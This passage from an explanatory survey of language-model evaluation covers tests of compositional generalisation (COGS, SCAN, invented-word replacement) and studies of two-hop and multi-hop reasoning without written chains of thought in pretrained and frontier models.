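The same network can also pass or fail the test depending on how the experimenter uses its output to select an object. *Deep daxes* (2020) found that networks can show mutual exclusivity if the training loss encourages it, or if the selection procedure takes into account how well other words would fit the object.

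Wu and colleagues raise the same objection to the test with "The cake on the plate burned". Many languages treat subjects and objects differently, so a learner that has met phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects could reasonably infer that they occur only as objects. The training data therefore do not determine the intended answer, which arguably makes the test unfair by the standard of Geiger and colleagues.

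In the worked example, the task "next code" gives 1 after 50, which is only a convention. If no anchor had the code 50, the answer 51 would be a reasonable guess, but the test would count it as a failure to generalise. An experimenter can add training examples that rule out the alternative, or accept every sensible answer and report which rule the network followed.

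## Testing models that were pretrained on web text

An experimenter who trains a network from scratch knows which combinations of entity and context are missing from its training data. With a model pretrained on web text, the experimenter controls only the fine-tuning data, and the pretraining text may already contain the combinations that the fine-tuning data leaves out. For example, the COGS training set uses "hedgehog" only as a subject, never in a sentence in which somebody sees a hedgehog, but a trillion tokens of web text almost certainly include such sentences.

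Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, compare testing pretrained models with a 1958 experiment by the psychologist Jean Berko. Berko told children that a creature was called a wug and asked what two of them were called. A child who answered "wugs" must have been using a rule for plurals, because the child had never heard that word before. If Berko had asked about slugs, the child could have remembered the plural.

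### Replacing the held-out words

Kim and colleagues used T5, a family of Google transformers pretrained on a collection of web text called C4. One of these models, T5-base, had scored 83% on the new combinations in COGS. The researchers replaced the 21 words whose contexts COGS controls and fine-tuned the model again, with five seeds per version.

In some versions, the replacements were invented strings of letters such as "bahufowu" or "dvalcxw", which the model processes as several familiar fragments. A search of C4 confirmed that it did not contain these strings. In other versions, each replacement was a single token, added to the model's vocabulary with a new embedding. Accuracy on new combinations fell to between 64% and 69% with the letter strings, and to 32% or lower with the new tokens.

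Kim and colleagues also added a control that COGS lacks. After training on "The bahufowu ate the cake", they tested sentences like "The bahufowu ate the donut", which use the word in its familiar role. The table compares accuracy on these sentences with accuracy on the tests that put a word in a new role:

| Held-out words | Familiar role | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 97% | 96% |
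| Invented letter strings | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| New tokens, random starting embeddings | 79% | 37% |
| New tokens, average of existing embeddings | 38% | 7% |
| Spare tokens that pretraining never used | 40% | 7% |

With letter strings, the model did no worse in the new role than in the familiar one, so there was no systematicity gap. The lower scores seem to come from the difficulty of handling unfamiliar words in any role. The model did about as well on strings of 15 or more letters as on shorter ones, so the number of tokens to copy was probably not the problem. Kim and colleagues are right that the 83% overstated how well the model handles words it has never seen. But the fall to 64–69% is not evidence that the model failed to combine a word with a new role.

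With the new tokens, however, accuracy was more than 30 points lower in the new role than in the familiar one, although the model had learned every training sentence that contained them. About 97% of its answers to these questions included at least one new token, so it could write them, unlike the networks of Lazić and colleagues that avoided new symbols.

Pretraining seems to have caused this failure. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test with a smaller T5, a version with no pretraining scored 75% and the fully pretrained one scored 28%. The gap between familiar and new roles was 3 points without pretraining and 48 points with full pretraining. Scores did not fall steadily with more pretraining, since the model scored 52% after 50 million tokens and 79% after 100 million. The shorter runs also used Wikipedia, while the full one used C4. One possible reason for the failure is that pretrained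 layers are tuned to embeddings like those of ordinary words, and a few training sentences do not move a new embedding close enough to them.

Kim and colleagues argue that a systematic model should do equally well whatever form the new word takes. They recommend choosing the form to suit the research question. Letter strings resemble the new words that people will type, and new tokens matter to anyone who plans to extend a model's vocabulary.

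### What else pretraining contributes

If pretraining helped only by exposing models to words like "hedgehog", models that had read no English should gain nothing from it. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) tested several such models on COGS. A network pretrained only to translate German into French reached 83% accuracy, compared with 63% for the same architecture trained from scratch. A version of T5 pretrained mostly on computer code also reached 83%, compared with 32% for T5-base trained from scratch. Pretraining on protein sequences reduced accuracy to 16%.

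The translation result cannot come from having read about hedgehogs in English. But the starting point was low. Csordás and colleagues got 81% on COGS from a transformer with better settings and no pretraining, so some of the apparent benefit of pretraining may only compensate for poor settings.

SCAN's "jump" test gave a different picture:

| Pretraining | Accuracy on "jump" |
|---|---|
| None (T5-base) | 0% |
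| Mostly English web text (T5-base) | 94% |
| 101 languages, under 5% English | 10% |
| Mostly computer code | 5% |
| None (translation network) | 3% |
| German-to-French translation | 63% |

Here pretraining on English text made a large difference to models of the same size, as one would expect if the model already knew "jump" as a verb like "walk". The translation network again improved without English text, so pretraining must also teach something more general.

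Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, extended the word replacement to SCAN's "turn left" test and to GeoQuery, a set of human-written questions that the model must turn into database queries. The replacement sharply reduced the accuracy of pretrained models. As expected, it made no difference to control networks trained from scratch, which had seen neither word before training.

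### Tests that disagree about which model is better

Replacing words also changed which models did best, and Sun and colleagues found that the existing tests already ranked models differently from one another. They scored six approaches on 18 ways of splitting four datasets (SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider, another set of database questions). The six were two pretrained models, T5 and BART, three ordinary networks trained from scratch, and one network designed for compositional tasks. BART got 79% on the new combinations in COGS but 0.4% on "jump" in SCAN, while T5 got 83% and 95%.

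Sun and colleagues compared tests using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The average over all 153 pairs of tests was 0.22. Six models make 15 pairs, so this corresponds to two tests agreeing on the order of about nine pairs of models and disagreeing on six. Only ten pairs of tests agreed strongly, with a correlation of 0.7 or more. Repeating one test with different seeds gave an average correlation of 0.76, which is roughly the best agreement one could hope for between different tests.

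Sharing a definition of generalisation did little to make tests agree. Agreement was 0.32 between tests that split different data by the same method, and 0.38 between tests that split the same data by different methods. It was only 0.16 among tests that all held out longer examples. Datasets written by people agreed better with one another (0.54) than artificial ones did (0.22).

With only six models, swapping two in a ranking changes the correlation noticeably, so the individual figures are rough. The low average correlation is still a good reason not to call one pretrained model more systematic than another based on a single test.

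### Checking that a name is new

An invented name is useful only if it was not in the model's training text, and realistic-sounding names are the most likely to belong to somebody already. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, took facts from Wikipedia about people, companies and products, and had a language model invent similar names to replace the real ones, such as an Australian-sounding name for an Australian cyclist. They planned to test the Pythia models, whose training text, The Pile, is public and can be searched for the invented names.

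Srinivas and colleagues looked up 1,000 names, half real and half invented, for each of eight relations, such as "was born in". Depending on the relation, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times in the training text, and the median invented name between 0 and 2 times. The method therefore mostly works, but some of the invented names occurred in the text. The researchers checked only a sample because they had too many names to check each one. An experimenter using the 200 names in the worked example can check them all and discard any that occur.

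When a model's training text is secret, other results from Srinivas and colleagues suggest a substitute for searching it. They trained a simple classifier to tell real names from invented ones using the model's internal state at the last token of the name. In models with more than 2 billion weights, the classifier ranked a real name above an invented one more than 90% of the time. An experimenter could discard invented names that the classifier classifies as real. This is weaker than a search, because the classifier may have learned how a language model makes up names instead of which names appeared in the tested model's training text.

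### The same questions about a real and an invented world

Even when the names are properly new, a model's failure is hard to interpret, because the questions may have been too hard for it with any entities. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by building two versions of the same world. It generates more than 6,000 documents from 161,000 connected facts in Wikidata, a public database. One version uses the real names. The other changes the dates and consistently renames everything, so that Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The documents and the 1,200 questions, each of which requires chaining several facts, are otherwise the same in both versions.

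Gu and colleagues call the difference in scores the *knowledge advantage gap*:

$$KA = P_R - P_S$$

where $P_R$ is performance on the real names and $P_S$ is performance on the invented ones. They measure it once when the model has to rely on memory and once when it can look things up in the documents. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a model scores 40% on the real version and 2% on the invented one from memory, and 80% and 65% with the documents. The gap falls from 38 points to 15. The first figure is what memory contributes when there is nothing else to go on, since nobody can know Caleb Ardent's birthplace without reading it. The second is the advantage that remains when the facts are available in both versions.

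In Gu and colleagues' experiments, access to the documents reduced the gap but did not close it. A remaining gap has at least two possible explanations. The model may answer from memory when it fails to find the right document, or it may handle familiar names better, as T5 did in Kim and colleagues' test. Measuring the gap does not distinguish between these explanations.

An experimenter can measure this gap and the systematicity gap together. One way is to fine-tune a model on the worked example twice, once with invented entities and once with real people, and compare the two systematicity gaps.

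### Adding new facts by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can teach a pretrained model facts about an entity invented for the experiment, but the model may already know the tasks. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, show how much this prior knowledge helps. They had a model with 1.5 billion weights memorise 100 invented facts for each of five relations, such as "mother of". A meaningless token stood in for the relation, so the training text linked two names without indicating how they were related.

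They then fine-tuned the model for a single pass on one ordinary question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", for 50 of the 100 people. It answered 76% of questions about the facts it had only memorised. In one test with books and their authors, after training on a single example question, the model answered every question in the trained wording and 76% of those in other wordings.

In the table's terms, one anchor was enough to extend the task to the other 99 entities. But the model already knew what the question meant and only had to learn which memorised link it referred to. The model had also stored the answer itself, so it didn't have to infer anything. The test therefore measures whether the model can access stored facts. A test of Nora's decade requires this first, but it also requires something harder.

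### New facts in separate documents

Chaining two new facts is much harder. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on 693 invented couples. The training data stated who was married to whom and where the spouse was born in separate documents, using 30 wordings. For 450 of the couples, it also included two-step questions, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" They then tested the models on two-step questions about the other 243 couples.

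All four models answered well when they could write out the spouse's name first, but scored no better than chance when they had to answer directly. The two open models gave the right city no higher probability than a city taken at random from the other answers. This failure matches what Karmim and colleagues found for unexposed people in networks trained from scratch. In both studies, each spouse occurred in only one two-step fact, a weakness in the design that favours memorising, as Balesni and colleagues acknowledge.

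They then tried to repair the failure in Llama 3 8B. They trained the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, so that the two steps would happen in the right order, but this did not help. They had not expected order to explain the whole failure, since facts scattered at random would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy was far below 50%. They also trained the model's tenth layer to represent the spouse, but the effect did not carry over to new couples.

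Zhang and colleagues' network did improve when they trained its upper layers on isolated facts, but they presented each fact as internal states, as the second step of a question would, whereas Balesni and colleagues used ordinary text. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model learns the spouse's name as an answer to produce, and that this form may not work as an input for the next lookup. *DiscoLoop* found evidence of a similar mismatch in much smaller networks.

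### One new fact and one old one

Balesni and colleagues got a different result when only the first fact was new. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on statements linking invented people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions such as who created Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-step questions directly.

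If the two recalls are independent, the model could be expected to score at most about 64%, so it achieved nearly a third of what its knowledge allowed. One of the sets gives people's countries of birth, and a model may sometimes be able to guess the country from the name, since "Virtanen", for example, is a common Finnish surname. A surname gives no clue about programming languages, though, and Balesni and colleagues regard the result as definite evidence of chaining.

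They were surprised that one new fact works when two do not. Ye and colleagues' experiments on small networks offer a partial explanation. Those networks could also use an isolated fact in the first step, provided that the second fact had often served as a second step in training, but they could not use an isolated fact in the second step. Web text probably contains many sentences that use a fact about Scala without naming the language, whereas a fact about an invented spouse has not appeared in such sentences.

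Accuracy also rose above chance when both new facts appeared in the same document during fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence of chaining, because a document that mentions Russ and later the city can teach the model a direct link between them. Yang and colleagues excluded a co-occurrence shortcut that works in the same way.

### Facts in the prompt

Experimenters can state the facts in the prompt so that the model doesn't have to store them. Without any fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B directly answered some of Balesni and colleagues' two-step questions when the prompt contained the two facts it needed, mixed with facts about ten other couples. Because the model doesn't have to recall the facts, a failure suggests that it couldn't find them in the text or couldn't combine them.

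Some models fail even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. A 2026 paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, which also includes Allen-Zhu and Li's study of invented biographies, tested models of 1.3 to 8 billion weights before any fine-tuning. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The model then had to complete a sentence giving the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years is right a third of the time, and no model reliably did better. Transformers with 8 billion weights reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the facts. The same models did well on standard benchmarks.

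Larger models can do this easily. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a lookup table for each step of a question. When the prompt repeated the tables and the question, the model wrote only its answers and got every two- and three-step question right, along with more than 75% of the four-step ones. Greenblatt notes that this requires only exact string matching. The results set an upper limit on how well the same model would do with facts from memory.

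### Frontier models and facts they already know

The best models improved quickly between 2023 and 2026 at combining facts from pretraining. Greenblatt's main dataset chains well-known facts in unusual ways, so it is improbable that any document states the answer to a whole question. For example, a question might be who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The model has to recall 43 and then the winner for 1943. Greenblatt also chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score under 5%.

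Models had to answer immediately. Greenblatt also tried adding a string of filler to the prompt, the numbers from 1 to 300, which gives the model more positions to compute at but no information:

| Model | Two steps, no filler | Two steps, filler | Three steps, no filler | Three steps, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

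GPT-4, an older model, got 9.7% of the two-step questions right under its best conditions. No model did clearly better than chance on the four-step questions.

The choice of facts affects these scores considerably. On a subset that Greenblatt expected to be better known, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. Yang and colleagues found an even larger difference between questions whose bridge entity was a country and those where it was a year. A single percentage for "two-step reasoning" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kind of fact was tested.

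*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that the model can chain up to roughly four or five steps without written reasoning, even when one or more of them needs a fairly rare fact. The limit for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was two or three. The post suggests that running the same layers repeatedly, as Kohli and colleagues' looped networks do, is especially good for this kind of task.

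None of these tests shows that a frontier model could chain two facts it had learned separately by fine-tuning. The facts in Greenblatt's questions are old and well connected, and the model has seen each of them used in many ways. Balesni and colleagues found failures on facts the models had not seen used in many ways, but they tested models from 2024, and better models may do better.

### When the model may reason in writing

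Written reasoning removes most of the difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below Opus 4's 31% on Greenblatt's two-step questions when it had to answer immediately, but 96.8% on the whole dataset when it could reason first. A model that writes "technetium is element 43" can answer a two-step question as two single-fact questions, because the bridge entity is now an ordinary token in its input, the form in which it learned to look up facts.

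A high score with written reasoning therefore shows that the model can recall the facts and choose the right steps. Written reasoning suits tests of whether a deployed model can apply a familiar task to a new entity. To test whether training on Nora's birth year changed the weights so that the model can give her birth decade directly, the experimenter has to make it answer without intermediate steps.

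Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt started the model's answer for it, allowed at most 20 tokens, and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. The near-chance scores on four-step questions are evidence that this worked, since hidden reasoning would have raised those scores too. Greenblatt still estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the Gemini scores.

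Each condition leaves out a different part of the problem, so an experimenter who tests a pretrained model on new entities learns most from running several of them on the same questions:

| Where the two facts come from | Written reasoning | What a correct answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the prompt | No | Combining the facts, with no recall |
| Both from pretraining | No | Recall and combination, unless the training text links the first entity to the answer |
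| First from fine-tuning, second from pretraining | No | Connecting a new entity to existing knowledge |
| Both from fine-tuning, in one document | No | Combination, or a direct link learned from the document |
| Both from fine-tuning, in separate documents | No | Combining facts that no text has ever connected |
| Any of these | Yes | Recall of each fact and knowledge of the steps |

If a model succeeds in the first and last rows and fails in the fifth, it has stored the facts and can combine them when they are in the prompt. However, it cannot use one newly stored fact to retrieve another.
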